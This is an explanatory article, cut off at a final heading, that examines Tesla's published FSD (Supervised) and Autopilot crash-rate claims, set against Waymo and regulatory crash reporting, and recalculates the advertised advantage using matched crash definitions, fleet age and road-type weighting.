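# Company-published safety figures for autonomous systems: what they show and how they can be checked

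## What safety figures do companies publish, and how do they differ from required or audited ones?

Companies that make self-driving cars, driver-assistance software and AI agents publish statistics on how safely their products work. Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, in 2018. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash rates for its driverless taxis. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers now publish safety figures for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. These are self-reported figures, which a company calculates from its own data and publishes voluntarily.

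In November 2025 Tesla opened a web page on the safety of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. Tesla recently renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), Tesla reported one major collision for every 5,109,476 miles that owners drove with the software in North America, compared with one per 698,781 miles for the average US driver. Tesla summarized this as "7x fewer major collisions".

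### The four parts of a safety claim

Any claim of this kind has an event, an exposure, a baseline and a period, and the company chooses all four.

A safety figure depends on which event the company counts. Tesla led with major collisions, roughly those severe enough to fire an airbag or a similar one-time restraint, and reported about 5 million miles between them. For minor collisions, the same software in the same cars went about 1.5 million miles between events, as TechCrunch reported in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. A comparison also has to count the same event on both sides. Researchers who spoke to Reuters objected that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with a national rate that includes far milder accidents, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

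Exposure is the amount of use in which the event could have happened. For cars it is usually miles; for an AI agent it might be tasks attempted. Tesla counted 715 major collisions over a little more than 3.6 billion North American miles, and the count would mean very little without the mileage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it does not require companies to submit mileage, so a company with more crashes than another may have driven many more miles. A company may also display a larger mileage than the one used to calculate its rate. The live counter on Tesla's page stood at 6.4 billion miles, well above the 3.6 billion in the collision figure.

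The baseline is the rate that the company holds its own rate against. Dividing events by exposure gives about 0.196 major collisions per million miles with FSD (Supervised), and about 1.43 per million for Tesla's US average. The rate ratio is the first number divided by the second:

0.196 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.14

A ratio below 1 means fewer events with the system than in the baseline. Here the reduction is 86%, and the inverse of the ratio is 7.3, the source of Tesla's "7x". The same 715 collisions show a much smaller advantage against a different baseline. Manually driven Teslas with automatic emergency braking and the company's other active safety features went about 2.3 million miles between major collisions, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*. Against those cars the ratio is about 0.45, an advantage of a little over twofold.

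The period over which events and miles are counted can greatly change a safety comparison, as Tesla's Autopilot figures show. InsideEVs reported that Teslas with Autopilot on went 7.63 million miles between crashes in the first quarter of 2024 and 7.44 million a year later. Teslas with Autopilot off went from 955,000 miles to 1.51 million. Autopilot's apparent advantage was therefore about eightfold in the earlier quarter and about fivefold in the later one, although its own figure barely changed.

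Public statistics also change, and they are published late. Tesla's method page lists 2023 as the most recent year of federal mileage data, so the baseline predates many of the FSD miles. By February 2026, the US average Tesla uses had dropped to about 660,000 miles per major collision, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That change alone would raise the November advantage from 7.3 to 7.7 with no improvement in the software. The advertised multiple has since reached nine, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) in Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company.

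### Whose driving the rate measures

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Level 1 software either steers or controls speed. Level 2 software does both at once, and the human must supervise it the whole time. The society's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), printed the rule for drivers in its chart of the levels: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". The rule applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and hands are off the wheel.

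From Level 3 upward, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, and NHTSA calls Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems. A Level 3 car may still prompt its driver to take over, which a Level 4 car never needs to do within its set conditions. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) gives the Level 4 example of a local driverless taxi, which may not have pedals or a steering wheel. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, although it can change lanes, take exits and turn at city junctions.

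The levels record how the maker has divided responsibility between driver and system, not how capable the software is. Tesla makes this point in *Article 39*, a dossier of safety evidence for European regulators, named after the European Union rule under which it sought exemptions for the software. A very capable system stays at Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise. Tesla also attributes its low collision rates to the whole arrangement, including driver monitoring and "the driver's ability to take over control", and calls any judgement based on the software's manoeuvres alone a mischaracterisation.

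A published crash rate for a Level 2 system covers the car and its supervising driver together. That fairly describes the product, but it limits what anyone can infer about the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program makes a mistake that would end in a major collision once every 10,000 miles, and that supervising drivers catch 499 of every 500 such mistakes. Car and driver together then have one major collision per 5 million miles. A program that makes such a mistake only once every 100,000 miles would have the same published rate if its drivers were more complacent and caught 49 of every 50. Without drivers, the first car would have a major collision every 10,000 miles and the second every 100,000.

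To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know how many times drivers stepped in. InsideEVs asked for that number, and for how often the system switches itself off, when it reviewed Tesla's Autopilot reports.

A crash rate for a Level 4 taxi should be simpler, because nobody in the car can correct the software's mistakes or add their own. Waymo therefore calls miles with no human driver in the car "rider-only" miles. Remote operators can still complicate the rate. Tesla's robotaxi service is separate from the FSD (Supervised) it sells to owners, and Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi remotely. Tesla had still reported its automated system as engaged in all five.

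### Who decides what to disclose, and who checks it

Public safety information about these products differs in who decides what the company discloses and whether anyone outside the company has examined the data or calculations. The company decides what to disclose in a self-reported figure, whereas a law or a regulator's order requires it to submit a mandated report. Figures of either kind can be audited or verified, meaning that an outsider has examined the underlying data or calculation.

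The main required reports come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, which makes named companies report certain crashes. The main outside examination is by the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved FSD (Supervised) for the Netherlands in April 2026.

| | No outsider has to check it | Outsiders have checked it, or can |
|---|---|---|
| **The company chooses to disclose** | Tesla's November 2025 rate of one major collision per 5.1 million miles | Waymo's injury rate, with detailed crash accounts on public file |
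| **A law or regulator requires it** | A crash report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order | The test data behind the Dutch approval of FSD (Supervised) |

A legally required crash report can still be inaccurate. Companies must file by a deadline whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it, and NHTSA publishes nearly all of it as submitted, apart from redactions. Companies also don't learn of some crashes in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not impose them, investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In its letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2026) listed "inadequate manufacturer awareness" of reportable crashes among the problems it had found.

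According to *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. If these reports fail, there is little to replace them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, urged NHTSA in April 2026 to continue the order, telling the agency it is the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind (IIHS, 2026).

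Waymo publishes its safety figures voluntarily, and outsiders can partly check them. According to a forum post, *Autonomous driving safety* (2026), a spring 2026 update covered 220 million driverless miles and put the injury rate 82% below that of human drivers in comparable conditions. Waymo must also report its crashes to NHTSA, and it describes what happened in each one. Tesla redacted every crash narrative for its robotaxis for most of a year, Electrek reported, and was the only operator of automated vehicles to do so. Waymo, Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and the others supplied accounts of several paragraphs.

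Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, ran into the same obstacle with FSD (Supervised). Koopman (2025) explained in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that nobody can cross-check Tesla's statistics against its reports to NHTSA because the company has redacted the relevant parts. Even an open record is weaker than an audit, because it lets outsiders check the figures but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

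The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, went further. Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, relays the RDW's statement that it had verified, tested and audited all the data Tesla collected during the trials. The RDW said it does not base approvals on marketing claims or outside statistics. It did not disclose what kinds of data it had audited or say whether it had examined Tesla's American crash figures.

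Official approval of a system does not mean that anyone has audited the company's own safety figures, even if regulators have received them. Tesla sent Swedish officials a slide claiming that cars with FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, according to The Next Web's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026). In the United States, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 to ask whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the crash data behind them. A spokesman for the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, suggested that Tesla give its raw data to a university and let qualified researchers verify it before the company drew any conclusions, which would require no new law.

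Outsiders sometimes calculate their own crash rates by combining data from different sources. Fortune (2026) combined the 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin that Tesla was required to report with an estimate of 800,000 miles for the fleet, which gives about one crash every 57,000 miles. The mileage estimate extrapolates a running total through November to mid-January. The 57,000 figure isn't comparable to the 5 million figure, because the required reports for automated systems include far lighter crashes than those that trigger an airbag. The estimate does give outsiders a crash rate, whereas NHTSA publishes only a count.

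### Safer than what?

People bring different questions to a crash rate, and each needs its own baseline.

Tesla's advantage is largest against the average driver, the comparison people will look at if they wonder whether more of these cars would make roads safer. But the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that is now standard. Koopman objects that practically every new car beats that average, with or without software that steers. The sevenfold figure therefore mixes the effect of FSD (Supervised) with the effect of owning a recent car.

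An owner deciding whether to switch the system on needs a comparison with the same car driven with the system off. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one. By Koopman's reading of the November 2025 figures, Teslas on highways travelled 8.9 million miles per collision with the system on and 5 million with it off, a factor of 1.8, whereas comparing with the US average would give a factor of 5.9. In the European dossier, Tesla breaks its 2025 data down by road type and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the software than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

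Those reductions are sizeable, but Tesla warns that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and drivers may choose to switch the software on when the driving is easy. That would be confounding, a difference between the compared groups that also affects the outcome. Tesla therefore asks readers to treat the results as associations, not as proof that the software caused the reductions. Koopman goes further and thinks a fair comparison of driving with the software on and off could favour either one.

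Buyers choosing between makers need to compare them directly, but the published figures barely allow it. General Motors claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles for Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, but that count leaves out every crash in which someone else was to blame. At the time of Tesla's November report, Waymo claimed 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. That is a 4.8-fold reduction, smaller than Tesla's 5.9-fold figure for highways, but Waymo used a more carefully matched group of human drivers and had nobody at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes.

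## What do Tesla's safety figures count?

Tesla's sevenfold claim compares two collision rates, one for cars using FSD (Supervised) and one for everyone else on American roads. Tesla calculates the first from data its cars send automatically and estimates the second from statistics that federal agencies collect for other purposes. Much of the dispute over the claim is about whether the two rates count the same kind of crash.

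### What registers as a collision

Tesla takes its definitions from a federal rule on event data recorders, the devices that save a car's sensor readings around the moment of a crash. Under the rule, an event counts as a collision if it fires an airbag or another single-use restraint, or if it changes the car's velocity by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Engineers call this change in velocity delta-V and use it to measure the severity of an impact. In its European dossier, Tesla labels a collision "major" if a single-use restraint fired and "minor" if the car only reached the delta-V threshold.

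"Major collision" is a slightly wider category than "airbag crash" because many seat belts have a pretensioner, which pulls the belt tight with a small explosive charge and can fire when no airbag does.

Because sensor triggers determine which crashes count, Tesla has little discretion over individual cases. Koopman thinks nothing useful can be concluded from Tesla's report, but he calls it good practice that the company counts crashes regardless of blame. However, sensor triggers miss impacts that barely slow the car. Former Tesla employees who had labelled training videos told Reuters (2026) that they had seen clips of Teslas hitting animals at speed without braking. Few of those impacts would count as collisions under Tesla's rule.

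Tesla's count can also miss crashes that hurt pedestrians. By conservation of momentum, a two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact itself. Unless a restraint deployed, Tesla would count that crash as neither major nor minor. Tesla partly acknowledges this gap when it explains why it didn't use the federal register of fatal crashes, which includes "non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". The omission doesn't obviously favour Tesla in the comparison, because a car that hits a pedestrian often doesn't need towing, and then the national figure omits the crash too. But it means the comparison covers danger to people inside cars much better than danger to people outside them.

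Tesla's major category counts a crash that bruises the driver the same as one that kills several people. Tesla publishes no separate rate for deaths because, it says, the cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone died. Koopman finds this a weak excuse, since Tesla must already report injuries and deaths to NHTSA and could take a sample of both from its own insurance business.

### The last five seconds

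Tesla counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Drivers who see trouble coming usually brake or grab the wheel, which switches the software off. Counting only crashes with the software on at impact would therefore attribute to the driver many crashes that the software led to. The rule also covers cases in which the software switches itself off shortly before impact.

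NHTSA's Standing General Order uses a much longer window, requiring companies to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. At 70 mph, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30.

Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to understand and respond to an unexpected hazard. If the software lets the car drift into the wrong lane at a junction, and the driver takes over, swerves, loses control and hits a barrier seven seconds after taking over, Tesla's rule doesn't count the crash as an FSD collision. The crash presumably goes into the count for manually driven Teslas, which raises the rate Tesla compares its software with.

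The shorter window has an advantage in a published rate, because a 30-second rule would count some crashes against FSD that it didn't cause. For example, a driver might switch it off to look for a parking space and then pull out in front of a van. The longer window suits NHTSA's order, which the agency describes as an early-warning tool for finding defects, since looking at a crash that turns out to be unrelated to the software takes little effort.

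Tesla's February 2026 totals, as reported by Drive Tesla Canada, allow a rough test of how much the choice of a five-second window could matter. FSD had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had a little over 16,000 in about 35 billion miles, a rate that would have produced about 2,000 collisions over FSD's mileage. The window could account for the whole difference only if nearly 1,200 more crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after the software went off, which is more than the 830 Tesla counted. That seems unlikely, but 200 such crashes would cut FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas from about 2.4-fold to 1.9-fold. Tesla could settle this by publishing the counts for both windows.

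### Crashes that the car cannot report

Tesla gets its collision data from transmissions by its cars. In a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal cite Tesla's warning that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems may prevent Tesla from capturing some events.

Damage is the more worrying cause of missing data, because the worst crashes are the most likely to destroy the transmitter. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the car was too badly wrecked. There are also doubts about crashes whose data did reach Tesla. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla has reported severe crashes properly. In the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, Tesla said it had no report of the crash, although the car had sent one.

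How much these missing crashes distort the figures depends on the rate and what it is compared with. Fatal crashes are a small share of those that fire an airbag, so missing a few would hardly change a rate based on 830 collisions, but it would greatly change a fatality rate. The missing crashes favour Tesla in comparisons with the US average, because the national count comes from police reports, which don't depend on a working transmitter. The effect should roughly cancel out in comparisons with manually driven Teslas, because those cars lose their transmitters too.

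### Where the "US average" comes from

No federal agency publishes a national rate of "major collisions" as Tesla defines them, so Tesla builds one. It takes the total distance that all vehicles travelled in a year, from the Federal Highway Administration, and divides it by an estimated number of vehicles in serious crashes. In the February 2026 version the division was roughly

3.3 trillion miles ÷ 5 million vehicles = 660,000 miles per major collision

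The mileage is fairly uncontroversial. For the crashes, Tesla considered three NHTSA sources. The Crash Report Sampling System covers every kind of police-reported crash, and about 72% of its 2023 crashes caused only property damage. Tesla rejected it as too mild, and rejected the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which covers only fatal crashes, as too severe. It chose the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), which samples police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla argues that CISS comes closest to its own major collisions and doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt.

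Even the closest match is not very close. A car with a crushed wheel or a leaking radiator needs a tow truck, but its airbags may not have fired. Tesla also describes its count as the total number of vehicles involved in CISS crashes. On that wording, both cars in a collision count even if only one is towed. Both choices make the average American driver look worse compared with a Tesla, whose collisions count as major only when its own restraints fire.

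Other features of the method lower the national crash rate instead. The mileage includes lorries, buses and motorcycles, but the crash sample includes only crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. CISS also covers only crashes reported to the police. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The share is probably smaller for crashes that require towing, so underreporting helps Tesla's case less than these percentages suggest. Tesla says only that the limitations could skew the average in either direction.

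### Baselines scaled from Tesla's own cars

Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highway driving, for other roads and for minor collisions. It calculated them from the single national figure and the record of its own manually driven cars. The federal sources don't contain matching figures.

For minor collisions, it worked out how many minor collisions manually driven Teslas have for each major one, and assumed that the same proportion holds for the whole country:

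US minor rate = US major rate × (minor collisions ÷ major collisions in manually driven Teslas)

Numbers in the European dossier make it possible to check this. From January to October 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 29,067 minor and 10,238 major collisions off the highway in North America, a ratio of 2.84. For the same kind of roads, Tesla's November 2025 page gave a US average of one major collision per 505,000 miles and one minor collision per 178,000 miles, also a ratio of 2.84. The only minor collisions counted in the 178,000-mile figure are those of Tesla drivers. TechCrunch's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* attributed both averages to NHTSA data, as most readers would.

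Tesla splits the national rate by road type, using the relative collision rates of its manually driven cars on and off the highway. It defends the method by pointing out that its fleet has more than three million US vehicles, operates in every state and covers over 30 billion miles a year. But the fleet's size doesn't make it typical, because these are miles that owners chose to drive manually, in cars far newer than most.

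The scaling means that any error in the national figure spreads to the others. Rearranging the formula shows how:

advantage in minor collisions = (US major rate ÷ manual Tesla major rate) × (manual Tesla minor rate ÷ FSD minor rate)

Only the second bracket uses data on minor collisions. The first compares the average American vehicle with a manually driven Tesla in *major* collisions, and it is also a factor in the highway and non-highway multiples. According to Tesla North, Tesla's page advertised seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor ones and five times fewer off the highway. If the national rate of major collisions is three times too high, all three multiples are too, although a reader could easily take them for separate findings that support one another.

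Koopman noticed that Tesla's oldest cars, built before 2014 and without active safety features, went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the highway, compared with 505,000 for the derived US average. Koopman wondered whether Tesla owners drive better or in safer places, or whether Tesla was missing crashes. Part of the gap could also come from the scaling used to derive the 505,000, which is not a direct measurement of off-highway driving.

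### The Reuters recalculation

On 28 May 2026 Reuters published an investigation that tested the national baseline. It first examined a claim Tesla executives had been making since July 2025, when the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. The board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure at the shareholder meeting that November. The figure came from an older version of the method, which pooled FSD with Autopilot and compared Tesla's airbag crashes with the national count of tow-away crashes.

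Marco Benedetti, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the comparison for Reuters. The federal data Tesla used also identify the crashes in which airbags deployed, so Benedetti could compare airbag crashes with airbag crashes. The tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed. Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because the method has other flaws that this correction does not fix.

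Koopman had raised the tow-away problem in November 2025 but did not estimate its size. By then Tesla had kept the tow-away baseline but changed its method to leave out Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. If the same correction holds for the newer figures, the sevenfold claim falls to about 2.4 times.

That correction may be slightly too large. Multiplying November's US average of about 699,000 miles by three gives one airbag crash every 2.1 million miles for the average American vehicle. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features went about 2.3 million miles between major collisions at the time. Modern cars with automatic emergency braking would then crash almost as often as a national fleet about three times their age, which is hard to reconcile with what safety researchers say about new cars. This is probably partly because Tesla's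 major collisions include crashes in which only a pretensioner or another one-time restraint fired, so the national figure should include more than airbag crashes. Benedetti's factor also applies to the older, pooled figures. On matched definitions, the November multiple is probably above 2.4 and well below seven. Tesla could narrow the range by publishing how many of its major collisions involved an airbag deployment.

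Reuters showed Tesla's methodology to 11 traffic-safety researchers. Ten said it amounted to misleading marketing, not a serious study of safety. Ten also objected that Tesla compares average human drivers with human drivers helped by the software, not with a machine. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

### The age of the cars

Even if both crash rates used the same definition of a crash, they would still compare fleets of different ages. Reuters cites S&P Global Mobility data that put the average Tesla at 4.1 years old, against 12.8 years for all US vehicles. Blind-spot monitoring and automatic emergency braking spread across most carmakers' ranges in the years between those averages.

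Tesla also publishes a separate rate for its oldest cars, mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles that have no active safety features. In the dossier, it presents them as the best stand-in for the average vehicle on the road, which is about as old. Comparing newer Teslas with these cars at least applies the same definition of a collision to both groups. But the older group is small, with about 250 major collisions over 214 million miles in the February 2026 figures. The cars were also expensive when new, so their current drivers may not resemble the average American motorist.

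FSD's advantage in the February figures changes with the baseline. FSD's own rate is one major collision per 5.3 million miles in every row.

| Baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average (tow-away crashes) | 660,000 | 8.0 times | 0.12 |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 6.2 times | 0.16 |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.4 times | 0.42 |

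The eightfold advantage is the product of three steps:

1.3 × 2.6 × 2.4 ≈ 8

The 1.3 compares the US average with Tesla's oldest cars. The 2.6 compares those cars with newer Teslas that have active safety features, and people drove both groups manually, without FSD. Only the 2.4 compares driving with FSD to driving without it.

### Tesla compared with Tesla

Tesla would not accept that the weakness of the national comparison undermines its case, because it bases that case on a comparison within its own fleet, where all the cars report through the same system. It says the US average only reinforces what the internal comparison already establishes.

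Tesla is right that this is methodologically the better comparison. Both groups use the same sensors and the same crash definition, so the tow-away mismatch disappears. Missing transmissions affect both groups. The comparison also removes most of the difference in age and equipment. The five-second rule still matters because it determines which group a crash belongs to. It also matters when owners choose to switch the software on.

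A 2.4-fold advantage, or 58% fewer major collisions per mile, would be a large effect for any safety feature, but it is much smaller than the headline figure. The gap is wider when measured in collisions avoided. FSD appears to prevent about 1.3 major collisions per million miles compared with the US average, but about 0.27, a fifth as many, compared with manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

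Tesla says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. Some researchers Reuters consulted called those totals meaningless. Reaching them requires assuming that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

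Vehicle age also affects Tesla's internal comparison, at least in the dossier it gave to European regulators. The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of the onboard computer and the one Tesla wants to launch in Europe. The manually driven group includes any Tesla with active safety features. Some of those cars are several years older, and they may have different brakes, tyres and crash sensors, and different kinds of owners. Tesla could remove this difference by limiting the manual group to Hardware 4 cars too.

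Tesla has since raised its advertised multiple from seven to nine. If the US average is still near February's 660,000 miles between major collisions, the new multiple implies about 5.9 million miles with FSD. That would be about 2.7 times February's figure of 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles that owners drove off the highway rose from 36% to 42% over the year to October 2026, so the newer figure covers a harder mix of driving than the original sevenfold claim did.

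## Does it matter where and by whom the system is switched on?

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas fixes the mismatch in crash definitions, but the comparison is still confounded because owners decide when the software drives. This confounding can be large because risk varies so much between types of road. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.0 per million on local streets, almost five times as many.

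### The miles that drivers hand over

Drivers of Level 2 cars use the software mostly on big, simple roads. Noah Goodall collected the evidence in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). In a study of Cadillacs, 99% of Super Cruise miles were on freeways. In a study made up mostly of Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with a speed limit of at least 55 mph. Owners also use FSD (Supervised) on city streets, but according to Tesla, highways still made up 63% of its miles in North America in 2025, compared with 46% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

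Safety figures also depend on the conditions in which a system is switched on. Goodall points out that some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow, so their record comes disproportionately from clear weather. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, a condition that is also dangerous for human drivers. Drivers often take back control for the harder parts of a trip. Autopilot users, for example, tended to switch it off to change lanes or to get ready to leave a freeway. The risky manoeuvre counts as manual driving, and so does any crash more than five seconds after the switch-off.

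Miles driven with the system on also differ from other miles in who is driving. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion miles on Tesla's counter by the roughly 2.9 million American cars equipped with the software and got about 2,200 miles per car, apparently over the car's whole life. Many owners must use it rarely or never. Those who pay for it may be older and more careful than other Tesla owners, or live in richer places with better roads.

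Drivers' choices about when to use FSD can also make it look worse than it is. Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on FSD to get home, and tired drivers may do the same.

### How much the mix of roads explains

In September 2026, Tesla put its European dossier online as a dashboard with downloadable tables (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*). The tables let readers measure one kind of confounding directly. They give major collisions and miles in North America from January to October 2025 for four classes of road. Highways have limited access, arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads serve only the addresses along them.

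Over all roads, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 in 24,990 million. The crude rate ratio, which ignores the type of road, is

(382 ÷ 1,912) ÷ (12,668 ÷ 24,990) = 0.200 ÷ 0.507 ≈ 0.39

or 61% fewer major collisions per mile. The same calculation for each class of road gives a less flattering picture.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Rate ratio |
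|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

The ratio for all roads combined is lower than the ratio for any single road class except arterials, which account for only about a tenth of the miles in either group. FSD's overall rate is low partly because so little of its driving is on local streets.

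To remove the effect of the mix, keep FSD's collision rate on each class of road but weight the four rates by the manual drivers' shares of miles:

(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) ≈ 0.262

This is the rate FSD would have had on the roads where people drive Teslas manually, if its collision rate on each class of road stayed the same. Dividing it by the manual rate of 0.507 gives a ratio of 0.52. The reduction in major collisions falls from 61% to 48%, and the manual rate goes from about 2.5 times the FSD rate to about 1.9 times. The mix of roads therefore explains about a fifth of the apparent reduction.

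The direction of the weighting doesn't affect the result much. At the manual rates, there would have been about 750 major collisions over FSD's miles instead of 382, a ratio of 0.51. For minor collisions, the crude ratio of 0.39 similarly rises to 0.48 after weighting.

Adjusting for road type also shrinks Tesla's reported safety advantage in Europe. Alvarez writes that customers in five European countries had 12 collisions in 102 million km with FSD, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times fewer than in manually driven Teslas. About 64% of the FSD distance was on highways, against 45% of the manual distance. Reweighting the FSD figures to match the manual road mix lowers the multiple to about 3.1, though 12 collisions are too few for a precise estimate.

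The mix of roads also changes over time, and here correcting for it favours Tesla. Between 2024 and 2025, the highway share of FSD miles fell from 68% to 63%. The overall rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 20%, but with the mix of roads held constant it fell by 29%. Tesla's critics need to make the same correction. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes among Teslas on driver assistance rose 160% on highways and 186% on other roads, which Motorhead takes as a sign that the software has got worse. At 2025 collision rates, the rise in FSD's off-highway share from 36% to 42% would by itself raise the overall collision rate by about 7%.

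Four classes are still a coarse way to sort roads. The ratio rises from 0.39 with one class to 0.47 with two and 0.52 with four. Tesla's consumer page uses two classes, highway and everything else. That split doesn't account for the fact that FSD's off-highway miles are tilted towards the safer streets: 29% are on arterials and 12% on local access roads, against 18% and 21% for manual driving. Finer classes might shrink the advantage further. The arterial class, where FSD does best, could include both wide suburban roads and fast rural ones, and Koopman cites Pennsylvania figures in which the fatality rate on state highways without limited access was 6.5 times the rate on the state's turnpike.

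### Goodall's correction of the Autopilot figures

Tesla's older Autopilot statistics lost much more of their advantage when corrected in this way. Goodall's peer-reviewed study covered the quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, when Tesla published only the average miles between crashes. The reports gave no crash counts and no breakdown by road, so Goodall had to take the missing data from other sources.

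He took the share of miles driven on freeways from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of the miles that people drove themselves. He took the difference in risk between freeways and other roads from a national study of the everyday driving of 3,500 people, whose crash rate off the freeway was 2.01 times their rate on it.

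Those two numbers are enough to split Tesla's average. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If F is its freeway rate, then

0.93 × F + 0.07 × 2.01 × F = 23.9

and F is about 22.3, which makes the rate on other roads about 44.9. Goodall then recombined the two rates using the national study's mix, 28% freeway and 72% other roads, and got 38.6. The same procedure barely changed the figure for Teslas without Autopilot, which went from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's crash rate had looked 51% lower in that quarter. After the correction it was 22% lower.

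Adjusting for road type cut Autopilot's average reduction over all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%, and left Autopilot slightly worse than manual driving in two of them. Road type explained about three-quarters of Autopilot's apparent benefit, compared with about a fifth of FSD's in 2025. Much of the difference comes from how the two systems are sold and used. People used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways, whereas FSD's mix of roads is closer to ordinary driving. FSD's advantage after this adjustment is also much larger, which counts in Tesla's favour.

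Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, an age group that makes up 12% of licensed American drivers and crashes at about twice the average rate. Reweighting to the age mix of all drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Goodall applied the same owner ages to Autopilot and manual driving, so the adjustment affects comparisons between Teslas and the general public but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving. He would have needed the ages of the people who used Autopilot to adjust that comparison.

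The method's results depend on figures taken from other sources. Much of the driving in the MIT study was around Boston, and Goodall had to treat every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), of the consultancy Exponent, applied the method to later Tesla reports in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*. They got a better result for Autopilot, with a crash rate consistently below the estimated highway rate for manual driving and a gap that widened over time. Like Goodall, they could correct for the type of road but not for the weather, the traffic or the driver.

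### What Tesla could not control for

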